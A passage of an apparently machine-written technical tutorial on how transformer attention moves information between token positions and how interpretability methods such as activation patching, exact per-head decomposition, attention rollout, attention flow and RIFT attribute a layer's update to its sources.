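# How transformers move information between token positions, and how the responsible parts of a layer's update are identified

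## What a transformer layer adds at each token position

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by keeping one vector (a list of numbers) for each element and revising those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Part of each revision brings in information from elsewhere in the sequence, and the rest reworks what the vector already holds. Telling these two parts apart is a basic task in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, because the part brought in from elsewhere links a model's answer to the words it came from.

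A language model continues a text by predicting its next token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. In the unfinished sentence "Lina is red, Niko is blue; Lina is ...", the natural next word is "red". If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token (real tokenisers often split names), the sentence has ten positions, and the model makes its prediction from the vector at position 10, the last "is". The word "is" doesn't favour red over blue, so the information that does has to come from other positions. Position 3 supplies the colour, and position 9 supplies the fact that the last clause is about Lina.

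### The residual stream and the layer update

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector with hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. All three occurrences of "is" start from the same embedding, so word order has to be encoded separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position. Many recent models instead rotate vectors inside the attention calculation by an angle that depends on position.

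Every layer then adds something to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. For position $t$ and layer $\ell$,

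$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Their sum is the layer update. In the usual arrangement the attention output comes first and the MLP computes $m$ from $x + a$, so the MLP at position 10 already works on material that attention has just brought there. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at position 10 and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary.

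The equation describes a "pre-norm" layer, in which each sublayer normalises its own input but not the stream itself. The 2017 model instead normalised after each addition. According to Scardapane's textbook on neural networks, *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (2024), the pre-norm version generally trains faster and more stably. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase information already in a vector by adding its negative.

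### One attention head, step by step

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The 2017 base transformer has 8 heads in each sublayer, and Qwen3-8B, an open model that many recent experiments use, has 32 in each of its 36 layers. We can take one head at position 10, the receiving position, as an example.

The head multiplies the normalised vector at position 10 by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the normalised vector at every position $s$ by a second matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Queries and keys are short, often 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply entry by entry, then sum) gives a score for that position, and a high score means the two vectors match. The head divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query. Without this step, long queries and keys would tend to produce large scores, at which the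 next operation hardly responds to small changes, and training would stall.

That operation is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

The resulting weights sum to one and form the head's attention pattern at position $t$. Suppose "red" at position 3 scores 4, "blue" at position 7 scores 1 and the other eight positions score 0. The softmax gives every position a nonzero weight, with about 84% for "red", 4% for "blue" and 1.5% for each of the rest.

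The sum runs only over positions up to $t$ because the causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. A model that learns to predict the next token must not see that token. Scardapane explains that the mask belongs inside the softmax because zeroing the weights afterwards would leave the later tokens' scores in the denominator, where they would still affect every weight.

What the head transports is neither the key nor the token itself. A third matrix $W_V$ turns the normalised vector $\hat{x}_s$ at each source position into a value, the head averages the values using the attention pattern, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ expands the average to the full width of the residual stream:

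$$h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_V\, \hat{x}_s$$

Vaswani and colleagues described the last step of attention as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so the attention output $a_t$ is a sum over heads.

A head at position 10 could not solve the Lina sentence alone, since it needs some way to prefer "red" to "blue". Three transfers could solve it. First, the name at position 1 goes to position 3, so that the vector there records whose colour it is. Second, the name at position 9 goes to position 10. Third, a head at position 10 matches the two records of Lina and copies the colour from position 3. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarises earlier experiments that found a similar process in real models.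 In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", for example, information about a linked pair gathers at the second member of the pair, and a later position retrieves it from there by attention. The causal mask largely determines this location, because information can move from the first "Lina" to "red" but not back.

The order of the transfers also matters. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a head reads earlier positions only at its own layer. If the model links "red" to Lina in layer 12, a head in layer 8 cannot use the link.

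### Why only attention moves information

Normalisation rescales each vector using the mean and spread of that vector's own entries. The MLP is just as local. In the 2017 version it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

with the same matrices at every position and no term for any other position. So if someone replaces "red" with "green" and switches off all attention between positions, the vector at position 10 stays the same at every layer, and so does the prediction. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point with a "zero-layer" transformer, which has only the embedding and the output matrix. The best it can do is estimate which tokens usually follow the present one, and after "is" that estimate would be identical for Lina and Niko.

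The routing component of a layer update is the part whose content comes from other positions. Attention output also contains local content, because a head's weighted average includes the receiving position itself. For a single head, the two can be separated exactly, because the average is a sum over source positions. The MLP output can also depend on content from other positions, but it can't be divided as cleanly. Once "Lina" and "red" have both reached position 10, the MLP's nonlinear function may combine them into something that neither contained. Beckmann and Queloz note that a head's value and output matrices also transform the information they carry and can add associated information.

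Some newer architectures replace attention layers, though often not all of them. Linear-attention layers drop the softmax, which lets them compress all earlier positions into a running state of fixed size. State-space layers also keep a running state. According to *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a position in Mamba2, a state-space design, can affect later ones by writing into the state or by making the state decay faster, which shrinks what earlier positions wrote. For example, "Niko" might weaken the trace of "red" without any later position reading "Niko".

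### Where a head reads, what it copies, and whether the model uses it

The four matrices of a head act only in pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the scores, and so where the head reads. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from a source position and how it writes this into the receiving position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the QK matrix has no further influence, and any two receiving positions that give "red" the same weight receive the same contribution from it. An attention pattern with 84% on position 3 therefore shows where the head reads, but not whether it copied the colour, the owner's name, or only the fact that an adjective was there.

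The information a head copies can be described in terms of directions in the residual stream. A direction is a fixed proportion among a vector's entries, and the dot product with a unit vector along it measures how much of that direction a given vector contains. Much interpretability work assumes that models encode properties as directions, so one direction might stand for "red" and another for "belongs to Lina". A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. Two heads can write to the same position without interfering with each other if they use different subspaces.

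The singular value decomposition shows which directions a matrix uses. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple steps,

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where step $i$ measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies this by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The singular vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $u_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. In the base model of 2017 each OV matrix has 512 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, because everything must pass through a value vector of that length. Rank counts even the faintest direction, so many studies report an effective rank, which discounts faint directions by a formula that varies from study to study.

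A head's attention to a position does not show whether the model uses the content there. Xu and colleagues wanted to know which inserted pieces of a prompt affect a model's output, so that software can track untrusted text. They proved that no amount of attention guarantees an effect. A head may attend almost entirely to one position while its OV matrix maps the content to zero, or a second head with the same pattern may cancel its output. A low attention weight does not rule out an effect either, because the content of a position also determines its key, so changing the content can change the weight. They constructed a head that gives a position a weight of about two billionths, but changing the content there raises the weight to nearly one and flips the output. They did not find such extremes in practice. In all 11,746 cases where they judged that a piece of the prompt had shaped Qwen3-8B's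 output, at least 11 heads gave that piece 1% or more of their attention.

One way to measure influence is the Jacobian. For a function that turns one vector into another, this is the matrix of all partial derivatives, each of which gives the rate at which one output entry changes with one input entry. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input predicts the change in the output. Xu and colleagues derived it for a single head, with source position $s$ before receiving position $t$:

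$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \hat{x}_s} = A_{ts}\, W_O \left( W_V + \frac{(v_s - \bar{v}_t)\, q_t^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d}} \right)$$

Here $v_s$ is the value at the source and $\bar{v}_t$ is the weighted average of all values. The first term covers the change in what the head copies, the second covers the change in where it reads, and the attention weight $A_{ts}$ multiplies both. If no chain of attention leads from "red" to position 10, a small change to "red" has no effect there. This analysis holds only for small changes, and replacing "red" with "green" is a large one. A local estimate can be badly misleading for a change that large, as the head with the two-billionths weight shows.

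Activation patching measures the effect of large changes directly. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs, replaces an activation in one run with its value from the other, and measures how the output changes. For example, the experimenter might run "Lina is green, Niko is blue; Lina is", replace the position-10 vector after layer 20 with the one from a run where "red" replaces "green" in the input, and check whether the prediction switches to "red". If it does, that vector contained the information needed to predict "red" by layer 20.

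The "green" sentence is a matched control input, identical to the task input except for the factor under study. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for Qwen3-8B by replacing a name with an unrelated token, such as "einstein is my friend" and "x is my friend". They patched vectors between the runs so that the final position could read the name only within a chosen window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers, but it did for many windows in the second half.

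The choice of control determines what a patch can show. Suppose the second input is "Niko is red, Lina is blue; Lina is", and patching its position-10 vector into the original sentence makes the model say "blue". The vector may have carried the colour itself, or only an instruction to take the colour from the second clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed longer lists in which a clause number, the name in the question and a direct pointer to the answer would each lead to a different word. With 20 clauses, the clause number controlled the answers of the small model Gemma-2-2b-it at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the name and the pointer had more influence.

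## Splitting an update exactly with algebra

An attention update comes apart without a second run or a control input, because every head computes a weighted sum. If we move each head's output matrix inside that sum, the attention output at position $t$ becomes

$$a_t = \sum_{h}\sum_{s \le t} A^{h}_{ts}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, \hat{x}_s$$

with one term for each head $h$ and source position $s$. Each term is an attention weight times the head's OV matrix times the normalised source vector. At position 10 of the Lina sentence, the 32 heads in one layer of Qwen3-8B contribute 320 terms. The 32 terms with $s = 10$ are local, and the other 288 are what attention brings in from elsewhere. If we record the weights and vectors during the run, the terms add up to the attention output exactly, apart from rounding.

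The terms can also be summed in groups. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sums them over all heads and over every position in an instruction or a piece of evidence to get that span's direct contribution to a later position.

A term from position 3 may carry information about other tokens, though. By layer 20, the vector there may also contain the name from position 1, and the formula assigns everything a head reads from that vector to position 3. The attention weights also depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs. The first records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns whatever the input. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the second run's output scores are a linear function of the tokens, so each score is the sum of the individual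 tokens' contributions.

In a model with a single such layer, a head's effect on the output can be written as a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. The table is the product of the embedding matrix, the OV matrix and the output matrix, and each entry measures how much attending to the first token raises the score of the second. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. In one trained model of this kind, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next. They also found errors caused by the separation of reading and copying. A head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending to "keep" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the receiving word affects only how strongly the head reads "keep", not what it copies.

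### How heads build on one another

From the second layer on, the vector a head reads is itself a sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers wrote. Substituting that sum into the formula turns one term into many. Leaving normalisation aside, suppose head 2 reads what head 1 wrote in an earlier layer:

$$\sum_{s} A^{2}_{ts} W^{2}_{OV} \sum_{r} A^{1}_{sr} W^{1}_{OV}\, x_r = \sum_{r} (A^{2}A^{1})_{tr}\; W^{2}_{OV} W^{1}_{OV}\, x_r$$

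The pair behaves like one head whose pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because head 1 changes the values that head 2 copies, and they call the pair a virtual attention head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) counts $(H+1)^{\ell}$ such products for $\ell$ attention layers with $H$ heads each, because a path goes through one head in each layer or skips the layer. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 products, and twelve such layers give about 23 trillion.

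Earlier heads can also change where a later head reads. A head's score before the softmax is $\hat{x}_t^\top W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_s/\sqrt{d}$. Both vectors are sums of contributions, so the score splits into one term for every pair of contributions, one from the receiving position and one from the source position. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when an earlier head contributes to the query, and K-composition when it contributes to the key. Later work uses the same algebra to split scores in other ways. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates the average query and key from what is specific to each position. One of the four resulting terms identifies tokens that a head attends to more regardless of the query. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes the score as a sum over pairs of subcomponents of the weights. These sums are exact for scores but not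 for attention weights, because the softmax is nonlinear.

In the Lina sentence, one head writes the name from position 1 into position 3, where it becomes part of the key (K-composition). Another writes the name from position 9 into position 10, where it becomes part of the query (Q-composition). The last head matches the query with the key and copies "red". If an earlier head had instead copied "red" to the comma at position 4, and the last head had read it from there, that would be V-composition. The per-source split treats the attention weight as fixed, so it attributes the last head's entire output to position 3. The answer depends just as much on the two occurrences of "Lina", which act through that weight.

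### Tracing paths through trained models

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a procedure that traces all three kinds of composition backwards using a single run. It first divides the score of one output token among the heads and MLPs whose outputs produced it. It then divides each head's share among the source positions, in proportion to what each position's term adds along the direction of the attention output. Next, it splits each position's share equally among the key, the query and the value, and divides each of those parts among the earlier components that contributed to the corresponding vector. It treats MLPs similarly, with neurons in place of source positions. The procedure continues until it has attributed the whole score to the token embeddings.

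Some steps are conventions rather than results of the algebra, such as giving a third of the credit each to key, query and value. Another is how to handle shares that nearly cancel, since dividing by a sum close to zero would greatly inflate the credit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein prevent this by keeping the divisor above a minimum size. Their token rankings passed a deletion test on all 15 short prompts with this minimum, but on only 53% of them without it, about the rate expected by chance. The exact minimum made little difference.

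They tested the paths on indirect object identification, a task in which a text mentions one name twice and another once, and the model should supply the other. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Alice". Wang and colleagues had already used patching to trace a 26-head circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and had described three connections along with the input each one uses. Name Mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads steer their queries away from the repeated name. The S-Inhibition heads get their signal, through their values, from Duplicate Token and Induction heads, which detect the repetition. Previous Token heads in turn feed the keys of the Induction heads. Chen, Plaat and van Stein started UNPACK at the later head of each connection on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by credit:

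| Earlier heads | Later heads | Input used | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition | Name Mover | query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition | value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction | S-Inhibition | value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous Token | Induction | key | 3 | 98% |

UNPACK recovered all three connections and identified the correct input for each. At the Name Mover heads, the S-Inhibition heads rank first for the query but only tenth for the key, a distinction that a list of important heads could not show.

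These rankings leave out the heads in the first layer, which otherwise rank near the top. With them included, the S-Inhibition heads fall to third place and the Previous Token heads to seventh. To find out why, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran matched control prompts with three different names, so that no name repeated. The known heads in the third to seventh layers appeared in the rankings 30 to 70 percentage points less often than with the original prompts, while the first-layer heads hardly changed. One Duplicate Token head's share of the credit at the S-Inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. Chen, Plaat and van Stein suggest that first-layer components act like a bias, making a constant contribution with or without the task.

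That reading is probably too simple for the first MLP. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, at a stage of training when the models do worse than chance on repeated names. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a control prompt without repetition improved the prediction at all five model sizes tested. So the first MLP responds to the repetition, at least at that stage.

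UNPACK also gives each input token a total, which is negative if the token counts against the prediction. In GPT-2 small, the first "Bob" receives 22% of all positive credit towards predicting "Bob", and the second receives only 7%. When no name is repeated, a name in the second slot receives 24% towards predicting itself and 9% towards predicting an unrelated name. Repeating the name therefore removes the extra credit it would normally get for being copied.

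The same contrast appears in every Pythia model from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, though it doesn't grow steadily with size. The first occurrence leads the second by 25 percentage points in the smallest model, then by 67, 81, 32 and 63 as size increases. At three of the five sizes, the second occurrence has negative credit. There is no independent true value to check these credits against, but interventions support the pattern in the smallest model. *Talking Heads* (2024) used path patching to find an inhibition head in Pythia-160M that feeds a mover head, and an induction head that feeds the inhibition head's values. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) applies a similar check to routes extracted from one run. Breaking those routes hurt performance on this task more than breaking random ones, although recovery was only partial.

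### Where a difference between two inputs can first appear

By comparing two runs, we can prove a result about routing without a credit rule. Suppose two inputs of equal length differ only at certain positions, and let $i$ be any other position. Let $d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the difference between the two residual-stream vectors at $i$ after $\ell$ layers. Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that in the first layer where $d_i$ becomes nonzero, the attention outputs at $i$ must differ between the two runs.

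The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs look up the same embedding at $i$, so $d_i^{(0)} = 0$. Suppose the vectors at $i$ are the same in both runs when they enter a layer, and the attention outputs at $i$ are also the same. Then adding the attention output to the vector gives the same sum in both runs. The MLP and its normalisation use only that sum, so their outputs are the same too, and so are the vectors at $i$ that leave the layer. The first difference at $i$ can therefore arise only in a layer where the attention outputs at $i$ differ.

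If "green" replaces "red" in the Lina sentence, positions 1 and 2 don't change, because the causal mask prevents them from reading position 3. Any difference at positions 4 to 10 must first arrive through attention. The MLPs at those positions can then enlarge, transform or erase it.

A changed attention output may still have several causes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues sort its terms by source: positions inside the edited span, positions outside it whose vectors already differ, and positions whose vectors still match. The last group can contribute only through changed attention weights. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they inserted selected groups of terms, one at a time, and measured how much of the edit's effect on the log-probability of a fixed response each group recovered. Terms from the edited span recovered a median of 73.5% to 93.9%, depending on the model and on whether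 the span held a rule or evidence. Reweighting of unchanged positions recovered at most 1.9%. Attention patterns could still matter more than this figure suggests, because changes in the weight on the edited span count towards the first group.

### Changed weights and changed contents

To separate those two effects, consider one head at one receiving position. Let $A^0_s$ and $v^0_s$ be the attention weights and values in the control run, and let $A^0_s + \Delta A_s$ and $v^0_s + \Delta v_s$ be those in the task run. Multiplying out the task output and subtracting the control output leaves

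$$\Delta\Big(\sum_s A_s v_s\Big) = \underbrace{\sum_s \Delta A_s\, v^0_s}_{\text{pattern change}} + \underbrace{\sum_s A^0_s\, \Delta v_s}_{\text{value change}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \Delta A_s\, \Delta v_s}_{\text{cross term}}$$

The head's output matrix then acts on each term separately, so the split carries over to the residual stream.

Suppose there are two sources with values $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the control run weights them equally. The output is $(2,1)$. In the task run the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the first value has risen to $(6,0)$, which gives $(4.5,\,0.5)$. The change of $(2.5,\,-0.5)$ splits into

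$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pattern:}\quad & 0.25\,(4,0) - 0.25\,(0,2) = (1,\,-0.5)\\
\text{value:}\quad & 0.5\,(2,0) = (1,\,0)\\
\text{cross:}\quad & 0.25\,(2,0) = (0.5,\,0)
\end{aligned}$$

The cross term arises because the head puts more weight on a source whose value is also larger. Neither change produces it alone, so assigning it to one or the other is a convention. If we change the weights first and the values second, the value step accounts for $(1.5,\,0)$, which includes the cross term's 0.5. In the opposite order, the pattern step includes that 0.5 instead. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring how input tokens support or oppose a response, splits the cross term equally between the two. Here that gives a pattern effect of $(1.25,\,-0.5)$ and a value effect of $(1.25,\,0)$.

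Experiments can measure the interaction between keys and values directly. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) compares patches that change only keys, only values, or both. The effect of the joint patch on the model's output differs from the sum of the separate effects. Across 256 patched spans, the predicted difference correlated with the measured one at 0.98.

Often the task input also contains tokens that the control lacks, such as worked examples placed before a question. *ICL-R* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth term for what the head reads from these examples. Because attention weights sum to one, any weight on the examples reduces the weight left for the question's tokens. This dilution is part of the "pattern change", and it would occur even if the relative weights among the question's tokens stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues train small add-on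 modules that reproduce the examples' effect when the input no longer includes them, and one of the learned corrections restores the dilution by scaling down the weights on the question's tokens.

### Context as a change to the MLP's weights

Some researchers describe the effect of context in another way, as if the prompt had edited the model's parameters. Dherin and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simple transformer layer, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to designs such as Gemma and Llama. Let $z$ be the normalised vector that enters the MLP when the context is absent, and $z_C$ the vector that enters when it is present. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. We want a patch $\Delta W$ that makes the MLP treat $z$ as if it were $z_C$:

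$$(W + \Delta W)\,z = W z_C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Delta W\, z = W(z_C - z)$$

For any nonzero $z$, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

because $z^\top z = \lVert z\rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. A column times a row has rank one, so the patch is a rank-one matrix. Gated MLPs, which have two input matrices, need one such patch for each.

This reproduces the inside of the MLP but not the layer's output, since the attention output also reaches the residual stream directly. Dherin and colleagues accounted for that direct contribution by changing the MLP's final bias. Gemma has no such bias, so Goldwaser and colleagues change a scaling vector at the end of the MLP instead, which works if no entry of the vector being scaled is zero. Repeating the construction layer by layer covers a whole model. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched Gemma 3 chose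 the same tokens without the prompt as the original model did with it. With a common 16-bit format, agreement was 87.5%, and a more stable version of the patch raised it to 98%.

The rank-one form follows entirely from matching a single vector. The derivation uses no property of attention or language, and a random vector in place of $z_C$ would also give a rank-one patch. The solution is not unique either, because adding any matrix that sends $z$ to zero gives another valid patch, and most of these patches have a higher rank. The theorem is therefore not evidence that context acts in a simple or low-dimensional way.

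A second token makes this clear. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, and suppose the context turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,2)$ for one token and $(0,1)$ into $(3,1)$ for another. The patch for each token alone has rank one, but the only patch that works for both is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank two. Whether one low-rank patch could serve many tokens is an empirical question, and the single-vector theorem leaves it open. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that their patches depend on the token and need recomputing at every step, and they present the result as a description of what context does, not as an efficient way to run a model.

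### Normalisation, MLPs and the size of a term

Normalisation complicates splitting a source vector into the contributions of earlier components, because it divides the whole vector by a measure of its size. Suppose one component wrote $(3,0)$ and another wrote $(0,4)$. Dividing their sum by its root mean square, about 3.54, gives the first component a share of $(0.85,\,0)$. If we remove the second component, the divisor falls to 2.12 and the first one's share rises to $(1.41,\,0)$, although it still wrote $(3,0)$. UNPACK treats the divisor as a constant, so its shares describe the run that took place but don't predict what would happen without one of the components.

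MLPs are harder to split because their nonlinearity can make two contributions matter only together. For example, a neuron might subtract 1 from its total input and output the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If "Lina" and "red" each contribute 1, the neuron outputs 1, but if either is missing it outputs 0. We could reasonably give each word half the credit, or give each full credit because both are necessary. UNPACK adopts the convention of holding the neuron's activation at its observed value and dividing the credit according to each component's share of the input. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by studying models without MLPs.

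Even an exact and undisputed term may be large without affecting the output. For a small change, the effect on the log-probability of a token is roughly

$$\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert \Delta b\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change in a span's contribution, $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that contribution, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. A large change at a right angle to the gradient has no first-order effect. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues measured the two lengths in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they ran in opposite directions across depth: where the contributions changed most, the output tended to be least sensitive to them. Ranking layers by the size of the change alone would therefore favour the wrong ones.

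*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the attention scores. The experimenters injected a vector into a model's activations and split the resulting change in the scores into a part due to the keys and a part due to the query. The two parts were of comparable size, but removing the key part changed the attention distribution 3 to 7 times as much as removing the query part. One possible reason is that adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output.

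Size is still informative on average. Chen, Plaat and van Stein scored components of five Pythia models by how strongly they feed later ones, then subtracted a component's output from the input of all later attention sublayers or all later MLPs. Among components of the same layer, the ranking by score matched the ranking by damage to the model's predictions fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. The scores are good enough to choose which components to test, but they have no sign, and the same content can push a model either way. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) found that one fixed vector, applied at the same strength, had opposite effects on Qwen2.5-1.5B's choice in two prompt formats.

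## Measuring information flow from attention weights

The exact split gives one vector per head and source position. Many studies keep only the attention weights, which reduce each vector to one number and are easy to plot. The weights don't show that, from the second layer on, the vector at a source position already mixes content from several tokens, or that the values a head copies differ in size and direction. Later measures account for these two factors one at a time.

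### Following weights through the layers

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that raw attention weights corresponded much less closely to the input words' effect on the prediction after the first layer. They trained a 6-layer transformer without a causal mask to predict whether the verb following a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. The model made its prediction from one extra summary position. For 2,000 test sentences, they blanked out one word at a time and ranked the words by the resulting change in the probability of the right answer. They compared this ranking with the ranking by the summary position's attention weights, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.69 in the first layer but between -0.11 and 0.29 in the later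 ones.

Their first remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input tokens. It averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one matrix $A$, with a row for each receiving position. Because the residual stream also carries each position's old vector forward, rollout mixes in the identity matrix, $\hat{A} = \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I$, and then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Take the three tokens "Lina", "red" and "is" and two layers with

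$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the identity and multiplying gives

$$\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.05&0.4&0.55\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.55&0.45&0\\0.265&0.295&0.44\end{pmatrix}$$

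In the second layer, "is" gives "Lina" only 10% of its attention, but the rollout gives "Lina" 26.5%. Most of this (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%) comes through "red", which attended to "Lina" in the first layer.

Attention flow, their second remedy, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from a token to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three routes from "Lina" to "is" have capacities of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 0.55. The totals for "red" and "is" are 0.5 and 0.55. With more layers, the routes share pipes, and a maximum-flow algorithm divides the capacity among them. At the last layer of the verb model, the correlation with the blanking effects was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, compared with 0.29 for raw weights. On a sentiment classifier, the correlation with gradients was below 0.15 for all three.

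In the example, flow ranks "Lina" and "is" equally because "Lina" has three routes to the final position and "is" has only one. The causal mask always favours early tokens in this way, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both measures would need a correction in models that use it. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) calculated in *RIFT* that, if every link has the same strength, flow grows in proportion to a token's distance from the answer, and rollout grows with the number of routes. In a 28-layer model, the previous token has 28 routes to the answer and a token 100 positions back has about $3\times10^{27}$. In the Qwen3 models tested in *RIFT*, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

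The paper's own measure, RIFT, uses only the route with the lowest resistance. Each link's resistance is one divided by its weight in $\hat{A}$, and a route's resistance is the sum of its links' resistances. A token's score is one divided by the resistance of its lowest-resistance route. For "Lina", that route goes through "red" and has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5, so "Lina" scores 0.20. "Red" scores 0.24 and "is" scores 0.33.

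RIFT was tested on 576 prompts with four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Some prompts listed records such as "river: M" and asked for one of them, and others asked for a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. In each prompt, 12 tokens were each replaced with a random alternative, then with a second one, and the change in the answer's score was measured each time. RIFT's scores correlated with the average effect of the two substitutions at 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the dataset. The effects of the two substitutions correlated with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71, so there was little room for improvement. RIFT beat rollout, flow and plain distance in every dataset, under a rule fixed before the effects were computed.

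All these tasks require the model to look something up, which suits a single-route measure. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token that held the answer to the final position was a single jump. A different measure might work better for tasks that combine many tokens. But direct reading also matters in less artificial prompts. Xu and colleagues found that, in prompts from real software, it carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a piece of text.

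### Accounting for what a head copies

Rollout, flow and RIFT as described use only the weights, so they treat equal weights as carrying equal amounts of content. Suppose a head gives the first token in a text a weight of 0.9 and a later word a weight of 0.1. If the OV matrix's output has length 0.1 for the first token and 5 for the word, the first token contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the word contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is over five times as much with a ninth of the weight.

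Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product, which is the length of one term in the exact split. They applied the measure to BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. Earlier researchers had noticed that many BERT heads attend heavily to the separator token between passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's values tend to be small where its weights are large, with a correlation of -0.69, compared with -0.06 for ordinary words. BERT's heads also copy shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones, although their weights show no such pattern.

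Length has its own blind spot, since two long vectors can cancel. Suppose three source positions contribute $(4,0)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(0,2)$, which add up to $(1,2)$. By length, the first two matter most, but together they leave only $(1,0)$. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore score each contribution $z_j$ by how close it lies to the sum $y$:

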